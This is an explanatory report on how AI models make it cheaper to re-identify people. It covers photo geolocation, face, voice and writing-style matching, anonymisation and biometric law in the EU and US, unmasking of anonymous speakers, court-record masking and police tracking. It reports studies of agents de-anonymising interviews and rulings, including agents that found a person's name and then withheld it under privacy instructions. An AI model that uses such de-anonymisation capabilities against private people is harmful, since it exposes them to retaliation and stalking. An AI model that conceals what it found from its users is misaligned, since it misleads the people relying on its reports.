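Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of the Flickr photos within 1 km and 7.5% within 100 m. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, which are not in Jiang and colleagues' published comparison, so a model may already be able to place 30% within 1 km. The 100 m forecast reflects how many photos show nothing that distinguishes one street from the next.

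The task in the 2027 metadata forecast combines a parser with simple clustering. The forecast is not certain because some people take most of their evening photos at a partner's flat or a favourite bar rather than at home. The Facebook forecast relies on tests from 2019 and on the company having little reason to change.

Specialised face matchers are far ahead of general-purpose models at strict thresholds, and training for general use doesn't target that kind of precision. The search-engine forecast is at even odds mostly because we don't know how many private people such engines have indexed with a name, so a better language model would change the odds very little.

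The forecast for gait is the most confident but has the least direct evidence. To identify people by gait, a general-purpose model would need a skill that no such model has been shown to have, on footage where the best specialised systems reach about 78%. For voice, the best published zero-shot result is GPT-4o-audio's error rate of 22.6%, which newer models may already have beaten. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 7.0% after training on 200,000 labelled pairs, so the obstacle seems to be training rather than model design. A developer worried about misuse has good reason not to provide that training.

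The two writing forecasts for 2027 could fail together if forums blocked AI companies from collecting their posts, or if most commenters began to write with AI. Either change would hardly affect the forecasts for faces and voice.

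## When the law treats data as anonymous or biometric

In the EU, the legal status of data can change when it becomes easier to identify people from them, even if the data stay the same. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't cover anonymous data, so a company can keep, sell or publish them without a legal basis and without telling anyone.

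### The European test

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage that VeraSafe reproduces in *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*, someone is identifiable if the holder of the data or another person has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. The recital in effect gives practical obscurity legal force, since data count as anonymous if linking them to a person would take too much effort.

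Identifying someone does not require their name. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, give the example of the only person on a street who is wearing a black suit and walking a dog. That description identifies them because an observer can pick them out and treat them differently. Linking two pseudonymous accounts can therefore identify their owner in the legal sense even if nobody learns who the owner is.

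The Court of Justice of the European Union set the limits of the test in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), under the law that preceded the GDPR. Breyer objected to German federal websites storing visitors' IP addresses. His internet provider gave him a new address for each connection, so only the provider, not the websites, could tell which addresses were his.

The Court held that data can be personal even if no single party has all the identifying information. However, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. German law stopped the provider from giving Breyer's name directly to a website's operator. After a cyberattack, the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider. If the German court confirmed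 that this route existed, the addresses were personal data for the websites' operators.

*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) dealt with data that one organisation can link to people and another perhaps cannot. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It labelled each comment with a random code and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect a code to a person. Some of those affected complained that nobody had told them their comments would go to Deloitte.

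The Court held that the comments stayed personal data for the SRB but could be anonymous for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking. It rejected the argument of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, that coded data are always personal as long as somebody holds the key. If Deloitte passed the comments to someone who could identify the commenters, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for the recipient.

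The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and at that time the data were personal for the SRB. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back, according to the official notice, *EDPS v SRB* (2025).

Cross-checking can now do more than in 2019, when Deloitte received the comments. A model could compare a comment's details and wording with everything its author has published, but it could probably identify very few authors from a few lines about a bank's valuation.

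### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, and it would not become personal merely because a later recipient could. The provision on later recipients would have weakened what the Court had said two months earlier about passing data on.

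Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the Commission's approach in a document dated 20 February 2026. On 21 October, the Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* says the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

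Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing definition therefore still applies.

Cheap AI agents would limit the effect of the Commission's version even if it became law, because an organisation whose staff all have an AI subscription could hardly claim that it lacked the means to search the web for an interviewee.

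### A redacted interview that costs a few dollars to trace

Suppose a university in Ghent publishes 1,250 interviews about people's work after removing names and employers. An agent tries to identify each interviewee, at $4 per attempt and $5,000 in total, and succeeds with 43, the number that Wen and Li verified in a real collection of the same size.

The low cost makes it hard to call these transcripts anonymous. Four dollars and a few minutes are not a disproportionate effort, and $5,000 is little for a data broker. The EDPB says that time and cost would not generally stop anyone from using existing techniques, and that agents will probably reduce both. It accepts that the extra information needed can still be hard to find, but expects AI to make this easier too when the sources are public.

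Publishing data also widens the group of people whose means of identifying someone count. In a 2024 case about an EU press release that did not name its subject, the Court considered whether readers, including investigative journalists, could identify the person using information from the internet. The EDPB's list of people who may be relevant includes colleagues, neighbours, unethical companies and criminals. The university can't solve the problem with terms of use that forbid re-identification, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition.

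The university also can't easily argue that nobody would bother, because the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change. The EDPB does let an assessor weigh the value of a name against the cost and risk of finding it, which is close to Ford's rule. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a related approach in its March 2025 guidance on anonymisation, which uses a hypothetical "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent and has internet access but no specialist skills. As agents improve, such an intruder can do more without those skills.

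Under the EDPB's approach, a collection is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, though it need not be zero. The search failed for 1,207 of the 1,250 people, which supports the university's case but isn't enough to make the whole collection anonymous. The university could withhold the riskiest interviews and publish the rest separately, though it would have to guess which interviews next year's agents could trace.

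Identification also depends on accuracy. In one of the EDPB's examples, an analyst infers the salaries of a large workforce but gets only one right with any significant confidence, and can't tell which. The EDPB does not count this as identification. An agent that returned 1,250 names, 43 of them right, with no indication of which were right, might not count as identifying anyone, for the same reason. But some agents give useful confidence ratings, as Li's did for the interviews with scientists. The EDPB sets no minimum accuracy and requires only enough confidence for someone to treat the person differently.

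Access restrictions are the university's best argument that the transcripts are anonymous. If it kept the transcripts on a secure computer without web access and let only approved researchers use it, the data might be anonymous for those researchers under *EDPS v SRB*. The transcripts would still be personal data for the university as long as it kept the original recordings with the names.

It could also argue that re-identification is illegal, since anyone who names an interviewee then holds personal data and needs a legal basis to use them. This argument is nearly circular, because it relies on the GDPR's protection to show that the GDPR doesn't apply. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but drops the assumption if there is evidence that they ignore a prohibition or that nobody enforces it.

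The remaining dispute is about timing. A university that published in 2023 could fairly say that no affordable agent existed then or was foreseeable. This may defend the original decision, but the university is still processing the data as long as it hosts the files. The EDPB says that anonymous data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and that the organisation is then accountable for what it does with them. It recommends periodic reassessment, though it does not expect organisations to redo assessments they made under its predecessor's 2014 opinion. A separate assessment is also needed for each person who has downloaded a copy, since the university can no longer control what they do with it.

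The published collection is probably personal data today. The locked-down version is a closer case. But the EDPB's guidelines are only a draft, and a court could take a narrower view of whose means of identifying people count. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### Lists and standards in the United States

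The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) apply to most healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. The rules allow two ways to deidentify a record.

The first, Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, places smaller than a state (with an exception for the first three digits of some postcodes), dates more precise than a year, voiceprints and full-face photos. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify the person from what remains.

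A transcript of a hospital interview might reveal that the interviewee is a forty-year-old nurse in Ohio who keeps a rescued greyhound. An agent might identify her from the combination, but the transcript would probably still qualify as de-identified because none of these details is on the list. The list ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, which might cover the only church-organ builder in a small state but is much less likely to cover facts that are individually common. The health department's guidance also says that knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge that its own records could identify someone.

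The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a person is "very small", taking into account other information reasonably available to that recipient. An expert working today should therefore consider web agents. Experts often choose an expiry date for a determination, but the rules don't set one, so a finding from 2019 may still be in use.

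State privacy laws mostly use a flexible standard. In California, data count as deidentified if nobody can reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer or link them to one. The company must also take reasonable precautions, promise publicly not to re-identify the data, and bind recipients by contract, which would be difficult for a company that posts transcripts for anyone to download. California also exempts patient data deidentified under HIPAA, so HIPAA's fixed list of identifiers affects state law too. States differ widely on whether aggregated data are exempt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anonymization at Crossroads as AI and Global Laws Pose Hurdles* (2025).

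The Justice Department's 2025 Data Security Program restricts transfers of bulk sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia. It generally doesn't exempt anonymised or deidentified data (Bloomberg Law, *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn't a Safe Legal Harbor*, 2026).

| Rule | What happens as identification gets cheaper |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Data that were anonymous can become personal |
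| HIPAA list | Little changes unless the organisation learns that it can identify someone, or regulators amend the list |
| HIPAA expert determination | New determinations become harder to justify, but old ones may stay in use |
| California's general definition | Fewer data qualify as deidentified |
| Data Security Program | Nothing, because removing identities generally gives no exemption |

The flexible rules give less certainty. A hospital can check a transcript against a list of 18 items in an afternoon and know whether it passes, but a company that relies on the GDPR's test may have to reconsider its answer whenever a better model comes out.

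### What counts as biometric

The law gives biometric data extra protection because people can't replace a face the way they can a password. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. An embedding that a face matcher computes from an ordinary portrait meets this definition, though the portrait itself does not. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

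The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has a broader definition of biometric data that doesn't require unique identification. It defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with those in a database. An accompanying recital gives examples, including the face, voice, gait, posture and typing rhythm.

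Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 limits "biometric identifiers" to retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes writing samples, signatures, photographs and physical descriptions. Its second category, "biometric information", excludes information derived from those excluded items.

| Clue | GDPR | AI Act | Illinois act |
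|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Yes, after technical processing | Yes | Yes, for a scan of face geometry |
| Voice | Yes, after technical processing | Yes | Yes, for a voiceprint |
| Gait | Yes, if it can identify someone | Yes | No |
| Writing style | Arguable | Arguable, but not among the examples | No |
| Photo background | No | No | No |

The Illinois act doesn't list prose style among its protected identifiers, so a company could compute a style embedding for every resident of Chicago without needing consent under the act. The act also excludes writing samples. Lawmakers may have meant handwriting, since signatures come next in the list, but prose style is unprotected either way.

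The act excludes photographs, but federal trial courts have held that it can still cover a scan of face geometry made from a photo. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the scan must be capable of identifying someone. On the evidence in that case, the numbers Facebook computed from the faces of people without accounts could not identify anyone, and Facebook did not keep them. A company that stores such numbers may now have more difficulty using that defence, because Rubab and colleagues showed that stored embeddings can reveal the names of well-known people.

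Writing style is more likely to count as biometric data under European law. A style embedding that can pick out one author seems to meet the GDPR's definition, because it results from technical processing and a writer's habits are behavioural characteristics in the ordinary sense of the words. The counter-argument is that biometric law concerns the body and its movements, including how someone types but not what they write. A model that identifies a reviewer by an unusual opinion about economic growth isn't measuring a bodily trait such as gait. No EU court seems to have settled the question.

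A photo's background isn't a bodily or behavioural characteristic, so none of these definitions covers it. The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply if the background reveals where an identifiable person lives.

### Face databases and the AI Act's dates

The AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. It also bans police from using real-time remote identification in public places, with exceptions such as searching for certain missing people. Other remote identification systems, which recognise people without their active involvement, count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity do not fall into this high-risk category.

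The second Digital Omnibus, on AI, changed the timetable. Unlike the GDPR proposal, it is already law.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on indiscriminate face scraping and most real-time identification by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other provisions | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for remote identification systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

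White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for the high-risk rules, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application still began in August 2026. The new prohibitions that the European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026) cover "nudifying" tools and AI-made child sexual abuse material, so they don't affect the rules on identification.

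In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission interpreted the scraping ban narrowly. The ban covers only facial images, so someone may collect voice samples without breaching it. It does not cover a search for photos of one particular person, so an agent could gather every picture of one woman without breaching it. It also does not cover image collections used to train AI without identifying the people in them, so a developer could train a general-purpose model on millions of public photos. The GDPR may still restrict both of these activities.

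Illinois relies on private lawsuits to enforce its biometric privacy law. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, though a 2024 amendment limits how often one person can recover. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement with Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from billions of scraped photos. People in the database are to share the value of a 23% stake in the company. Such liability makes a face search engine more expensive to run but does little to deter an anonymous stranger from identifying someone.

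### Asking a general-purpose model for a name

Suppose the manager of a shop in Lyon photographs a customer and asks a chatbot who she is. The GDPR's rule on biometric data depends on what the data are and why someone processes them, not on whether the model was built for face recognition. The manager's aim of identifying her meets the purpose requirement, but it is unclear whether the chatbot carries out the technical processing the rule also requires.

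A face matcher clearly processes biometric data. A general-purpose model also turns the picture into numbers, but these represent the whole scene, and the model might get the woman's name from a badge. If it recognises her face, the prohibition on processing biometric data probably applies, and the manager would need her explicit consent or another exception. If it reads the badge, only the ordinary data protection rules apply.

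The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a private person. The Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly, holding that it does not cover publishing information about other people on an open website (2003) or filming the street with a home security camera (2014). Someone who identifies a stranger and posts the name would probably lose the exemption. Someone who tells nobody has a stronger claim to it, even if they are a stalker. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the chatbot.

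The company may also hold personal data in the model itself. The EDPB has said that a model may contain personal data if people can extract that data with queries. Its draft guidelines also treat prompting a model for new information about a particular person as a possible form of inference. A model that connects a reviewer's prose to their name fits this description fairly well. The model is much less likely to contain anything about someone who does not appear in its training data.

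Classification under the AI Act depends much more on the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. If a general-purpose chatbot's terms forbid identifying strangers, it is unlikely to count as a remote identification system just because one shop manager ignores them. But if the shop connects the model to its cameras and a gallery of suspected shoplifters, it changes the intended purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that apply from December 2027. An individual who uses the chatbot for purely personal reasons has no duties as a user under the act.

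The act requires a database, which creates another gap. An agent that sends a photo to a face search engine is comparing it with a database, but a model that recognises a film star from training has no database in the usual sense. Its parameters arguably serve the same function, though this stretches the definition. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May cover intended purpose, biometric systems and agents made of several components. A final version could settle some of these cases.

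The user's motive matters less in Illinois, because the act applies to any private entity, including an individual, and has no household exemption. The customer would have to show that the manager or the AI company obtained a scan of her face geometry, and it is uncertain whether using a model that processes the whole picture counts as obtaining one. Her case would be much stronger if an agent ran a standard face matcher.

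If the manager pasted in an anonymous complaint and asked who wrote it, the Illinois act would not protect the writer. In Lyon, the GDPR would still require a legal basis for the search. But unless a court accepted that writing style is biometric, the manager would not need the writer's explicit consent and could argue that the shop had a legitimate interest in knowing who complained.

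## Anonymous speech, court records and movement in public

A customer who wrote the same anonymous complaint in Ohio would have a constitutional right to leave it unsigned, but that right restrains the government, not the shop. US law sets conditions for when a court will help unmask a writer, based on the assumption that anyone trying to do so will need that help. The rules that protect people in court records, and people whom the police track in public, are also based on the assumption that identifying or following someone takes a lot of work.

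### Speakers and subpoenas

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at public meetings in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign leaflets to name their author, and the state elections commission fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the requirement violated the First Amendment. Justice Stevens, who had also written the 1989 opinion on practical obscurity, reasoned that anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation.

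McIntyre handed out the leaflets openly, and a school official who supported the tax saw her and later reported her. The ruling stops a state from making such authors sign their work, but it does not guarantee that they will go unrecognised.

An online speaker's name is usually in the records of a website or internet provider, so someone who wants to sue has to obtain it with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Many state courts follow one of two tests before they allow this. The first comes from a 2001 case in New Jersey, in which the software company Dendrite wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticised it on a message board. Under the *Dendrite* test:

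1. The plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, for instance by posting on the same board, and allow time for a response.
2. The plaintiff must specify the exact statements it objects to.
3. It must produce enough evidence to support each element of its claim.
4. The court then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite failed to unmask one of its critics because it had not shown that his posts harmed it.

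The second test comes from *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), in which a town councilman sued over anonymous comments on a local website. Delaware's Supreme Court kept the requirement to notify the speaker. It also required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case too weak for trial. The plaintiff did not need evidence on points that he could not prove without the speaker's name. The court dropped the separate weighing of interests as unnecessary. The councilman lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the comments as statements of fact.

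Both tests limit what a court may order, so they don't apply when a company pastes a post into a model and asks who wrote it. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55.5% of the confidential ICML reviews that Desai and colleagues gave it. If a model has learned enough about a writer, a plaintiff may already be able to identify them without going to court. The model almost always fails to identify someone who rarely posts, and the platform's records are often still the best way to get their name.

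Under *Dendrite*, a company must show that it has a case before it learns a speaker's name. A model also lets the company get a name first and then decide whether to sue, dismiss an employee or do nothing. Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief* (2024) describes a brief supporting the *Dendrite* test, which argued that notice tells speakers they may be unmasked and gives them a chance to challenge the subpoena. Speakers named by a model get neither the notice nor the chance to object, because there is no subpoena.

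Courts could fix part of this. A company that sues the person a model named still has to prove that she wrote the post, and it will probably demand that she say under oath whether she did. A judge could require the company to pass the *Dendrite* test before she has to answer. That would not help an employee whose boss never goes to court. Legislatures could forbid employers to punish people for lawful posts, much as whistleblower laws forbid retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. A law against the guessing itself would raise First Amendment problems, because saying who probably wrote a public text is also speech. Platforms can guard their account records, but that would not stop a model from guessing the author from the public text.

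### How much a model's answer proves

Forensic scientists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | she wrote it) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it)

The ratio shows how far the evidence should move an opinion that rests on everything else in the case:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

Suppose a model attributes an anonymous blog post about hospital staffing to a particular nurse. If it would name her half the time when she had written the post, and once in 1,000 times when somebody else had, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001, or 500. If the post contains facts that only the 40 people on her ward knew, and each was equally likely to have written it, the odds that she wrote it are 1 to 39 before the model's answer and about 13 to 1 afterwards, a probability of 93%. If 10,000 hospital workers were equally likely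 to have written the post, the same answer leaves a probability of about 5%.

The assumed error rate of one in 1,000 is the weak point, because nobody has measured it for her and it differs from person to person. A nurse who already writes a popular blog about staffing is an obvious guess, so a model will probably name her wrongly more often than it wrongly names her colleagues.

The hospital could also count the same clue twice. If the model chose the nurse because the post describes her ward, its answer isn't independent evidence once the hospital has used the ward to narrow the pool to 40 people.

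The model's stated confidence doesn't solve these problems, because it already includes assumptions about who was likely to have written the text, which a court has to judge from the rest of the evidence. According to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), leading conventional methods typically produce similarity scores, and none gives a well-calibrated likelihood ratio without a separate calibration model. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes a language-model method that treats authorship as a question of probability, which is more useful to a court than a name alone but would still need calibration.

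For now, a model's answer deserves about as much weight as an anonymous tip. It can justify a closer look, such as a comparison with the nurse's known writing using a method with measured error rates, but it should not be enough to fire her. US federal rules already require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they make factual claims in a lawsuit. A judge could use those rules to penalise a lawyer who sued her based only on the model's answer.

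### How courts publish names

American courts normally publish the names of the parties. Federal rules for civil cases require people to shorten Social Security and bank account numbers to the last four digits, birth dates to the year, and children's names to initials. An adult who wants to sue as "Jane Doe" generally needs the judge's permission. In immigration and Social Security cases, the rules deliberately preserve practical obscurity by letting most outsiders read the full file only at the courthouse, although they can read the judge's opinion online.

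Courts in most EU countries remove the names of private individuals before they publish a ruling. Since July 2018, the Court of Justice has done the same for private individuals in cases referred by national courts. German courts publish very few of their rulings, which protects people even more effectively. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report for Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners, cites a survey of regional, administrative and higher state courts in which the share of judgments in official databases ranged from 1.5% in Rhineland-Palatinate to 5.6% in Bavaria. The report suggests that these figures are low partly because anonymising rulings takes work.

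The American and European systems are vulnerable to different uses of AI. An agent searching US records seldom needs to re-identify anyone. It can search many courts' databases for one name, discard the records of other people with that name, and summarize every eviction, divorce and bankruptcy it finds. The summary would resemble the rap sheet in the Reporters Committee case, except that the government would not have compiled it. In Europe, an agent first has to work out who a ruling is about.

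### Attempts to undo the masking

In *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) asked 54 law students to recover the masked details in 50 published decisions, with internet access and 35 minutes for each decision. The decisions contained 484 masked items, including people, companies, cities and dates, and the students confidently reported recovering 184 of them. More than one student answered for some items, which made 379 confident answers in total. The researchers could check 294 of these against public sources, and they confirmed 262.

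Initials hid names least effectively. "City B" identifies the city if only one city in the court's district begins with B. Sometimes the court had masked a name everywhere except in one place. The students recovered cities more easily than people's names, so the 184 items do not mean that 184 litigants were exposed.

*Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) reports more reassuring results. Six people tried to identify those involved in ten carefully masked verdicts from a German district court, chosen because they contained many indirect clues. Nobody identified a private individual, and there were many false matches. One false match relied on a press report of a similar accident whose date was exactly a month off. When Evert's group examined 17 more prominent cases, a few attempts succeeded, mostly because newspapers had covered the case.

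Language models did poorly at identifying people in anonymised court rulings in the main published test. *Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested several models on 7,673 rulings that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court issued in 2019. The court checked the models' guesses, since only it knew the names. Two small models trained on Swiss legal texts identified one person, and the others identified nobody. GPT-4 received only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most plausible guesses. It consistently replied that the person was not in the text, which may reflect its privacy training more than its ability.

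The researchers then linked seven rulings to news coverage by hand. When a search system supplied passages from about 1,700 articles, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name for five of the seven people, and the full name for one. It failed on the two rulings that humans had found easiest. Given the right articles, even a 2023 model could often connect a ruling to a person. Finding those articles took the researchers a lot of manual work, but a web agent can now attempt it by itself.

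No newer published test of a language model on court rulings seems to exist, and *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still relies on the Swiss study for this risk. The closest substitute is a test on artificial interviews that Wen and Li generated. They sampled interviews that agents had already traced, then masked named entities such as organisations and places, much as a court would. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

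The 85.3% figure would be far too high for an ordinary court case. The interviews were based on people who had publicised themselves, the sample included only people whom agents could already trace, and an attempt counted as a success if any one of several agents succeeded. A tenant in a dispute over a leaking roof probably has no web page that mentions it. Masking therefore still seems to protect most private litigants, but it is weak if a newspaper has covered the case.

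Price matters less here than for a private investigator's work. Deuber and colleagues spent about €7 per attack, excluding the cost of recruiting and supervising the students, while Lermen and colleagues' web agent cost $1 to $4 per person. The larger change is in volume. Going through the Swiss rulings at the students' pace would take about 4,200 hours. An agent could attempt each ruling once for at most about $31,000, with no need to recruit 54 law students.

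### What courts and legislatures can do about records

European courts are well placed to fix weaknesses in their anonymization because they decide what to publish. They can stop using real initials and, as Nyffenegger and colleagues recommend, try to re-identify the people in their own rulings before release. An agent could run this test cheaply, but a court would have to run the model itself to avoid sending an unpublished ruling to an outside company.

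A court should also examine what the agent found, even if the agent gave no name. In 37% of the answers where Wen and Li's agents withheld the name after privacy instructions, the agent had already found it while searching.

Software can improve the masking itself. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert reports that a specially trained model found about 99% of direct identifiers in tenancy and traffic rulings. If its mistakes were independent, the model would still miss at least one identifier in about 18% of rulings that contained 20. In practice mistakes cluster, as when one system missed a witness's surname, Wiese, throughout a ruling because the name is also the German word for "meadow". Evert argues that adding a human checker may not help, because people overlook names too and pay less attention as the software improves.

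An anonymised ruling still has to include the facts it depends on. A malpractice judgment may depend on whether the doctor was a specialist, and a reader can't follow it if the court omits the speciality or substitutes a false one. Bloomberg Law's 2026 commentary describes anonymisation as a temporary technical condition rather than a permanent legal status. That is awkward for courts, because their rulings are supposed to stay available for decades. A court can withdraw a ruling if a later model identifies the people in it, but others may already have copied it.

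US legislatures can seal or erase old records, and courts can restrict bulk downloads. Both measures work best before commercial databases copy the records. Judges could also let more people sue under pseudonyms, though this would make it somewhat harder for the public to see who uses the courts and how the courts treat them.

### From the thermal imager to the phone record

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches by the government. If a police method counts as a search, officers usually need a warrant. Watching someone walk down a street has traditionally not counted as a search, because anyone there could do the same.

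In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court reasoned that the device was not in general public use and revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going inside. In dissent, Justice Stevens called the condition about public use "somewhat perverse", since the threat to privacy grows as intrusive devices become more common, and he pointed out that anyone could already rent a thermal imager.

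In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for four weeks. The majority called this a search because the officers had physically intruded on the car. In separate opinions, five justices reasoned that such long tracking also violated an expectation of privacy. Justice Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", since following a car for a month had cost so much that police rarely did it.

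This reasoning supports the aggregation argument that a collection of facts can invade privacy even if each fact is open to view. A neighbour may see a woman leave home at eight, and a stranger may see her enter a cancer clinic at nine. Neither knows that she goes there every Tuesday and visits a lawyer afterwards. A month of tracking would show all of it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to records of which masts a mobile phone had used, even though a phone company held the records and the police had not followed anyone.

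The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the robbery. Google first sent location data without names for 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine, asked for two hours of those users' movements, and then requested the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

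On 29 June 2026 the Court held that obtaining the suspect's location data was a search. The data located his phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes. The Government argued that the period was too short to count, but the Court replied that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't begin only when an intrusion "goes too far". A suspect therefore no longer needs to show that police compiled weeks of phone location records.

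The decision was 6–3, but as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes, Justice Kagan wrote for only five of the six. Justice Gorsuch would have replaced the test based on expectations of privacy with one based on property. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had made the search reasonable.

### If everyone has the tool

Anyone with a subscription can now ask a model to locate photos, compare faces and put together a timeline. A prosecutor could cite *Kyllo*, which protected people from warrantless searches using technology not in general public use, to argue that police need no warrant to do the same with the same product.

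Older cases give the argument some support. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Court held that police had not searched a greenhouse by looking into it from a helicopter at 400 feet. Justice O'Connor, whose vote was needed for the result, thought the outcome depended on whether members of the public flew at that height often enough. By that reasoning, if people routinely used smart glasses to identify strangers, a pedestrian could hardly expect to stay anonymous.

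There are good replies to this argument. *Kyllo* was about devices that reveal the inside of a home, and the Court has not made public use the test for tracking people. Anyone could buy a GPS tracker in 2012, yet five justices still objected to four weeks of GPS tracking. *Chatrie* also repeats *Kyllo*'s statement that the Court tries to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted, a standard that doesn't fall every time a product gets cheaper. And a private citizen can ask a chatbot to analyse a location history but, unlike the police, can't make Google hand one over.

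Those replies are weaker if police use only what anyone can find. Suppose a detective asks an AI agent to reconstruct a woman's past year from public photos, race results and her friends' posts. Looking at any one of these sources would not normally be a search. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* relied partly on the fact that phone users don't share their location in any ordinary sense, whereas people do choose to post photos. The woman could reply that it was her friends who chose to post, and that nobody published the finished timeline.

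Lower courts have ruled both ways. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme that photographed most of the city from aircraft. People appeared only as dots, but police could work out who they were by combining the images with other information. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to a blog post by Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. The US Supreme Court has not decided whether compiling a timeline entirely from public posts is a search.

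So far, phones have done more than general-purpose models to make tracking people easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro located about a fifth of everyday Californian photos to within 564 metres, while Google's records placed Chatrie's phone to within 20 metres, minute after minute. Models are more useful for linking existing records, such as footage from several cameras. Tracking someone who carries a phone was already easy before these models, but tracking someone who leaves the phone at home and avoids cameras is still usually hard.

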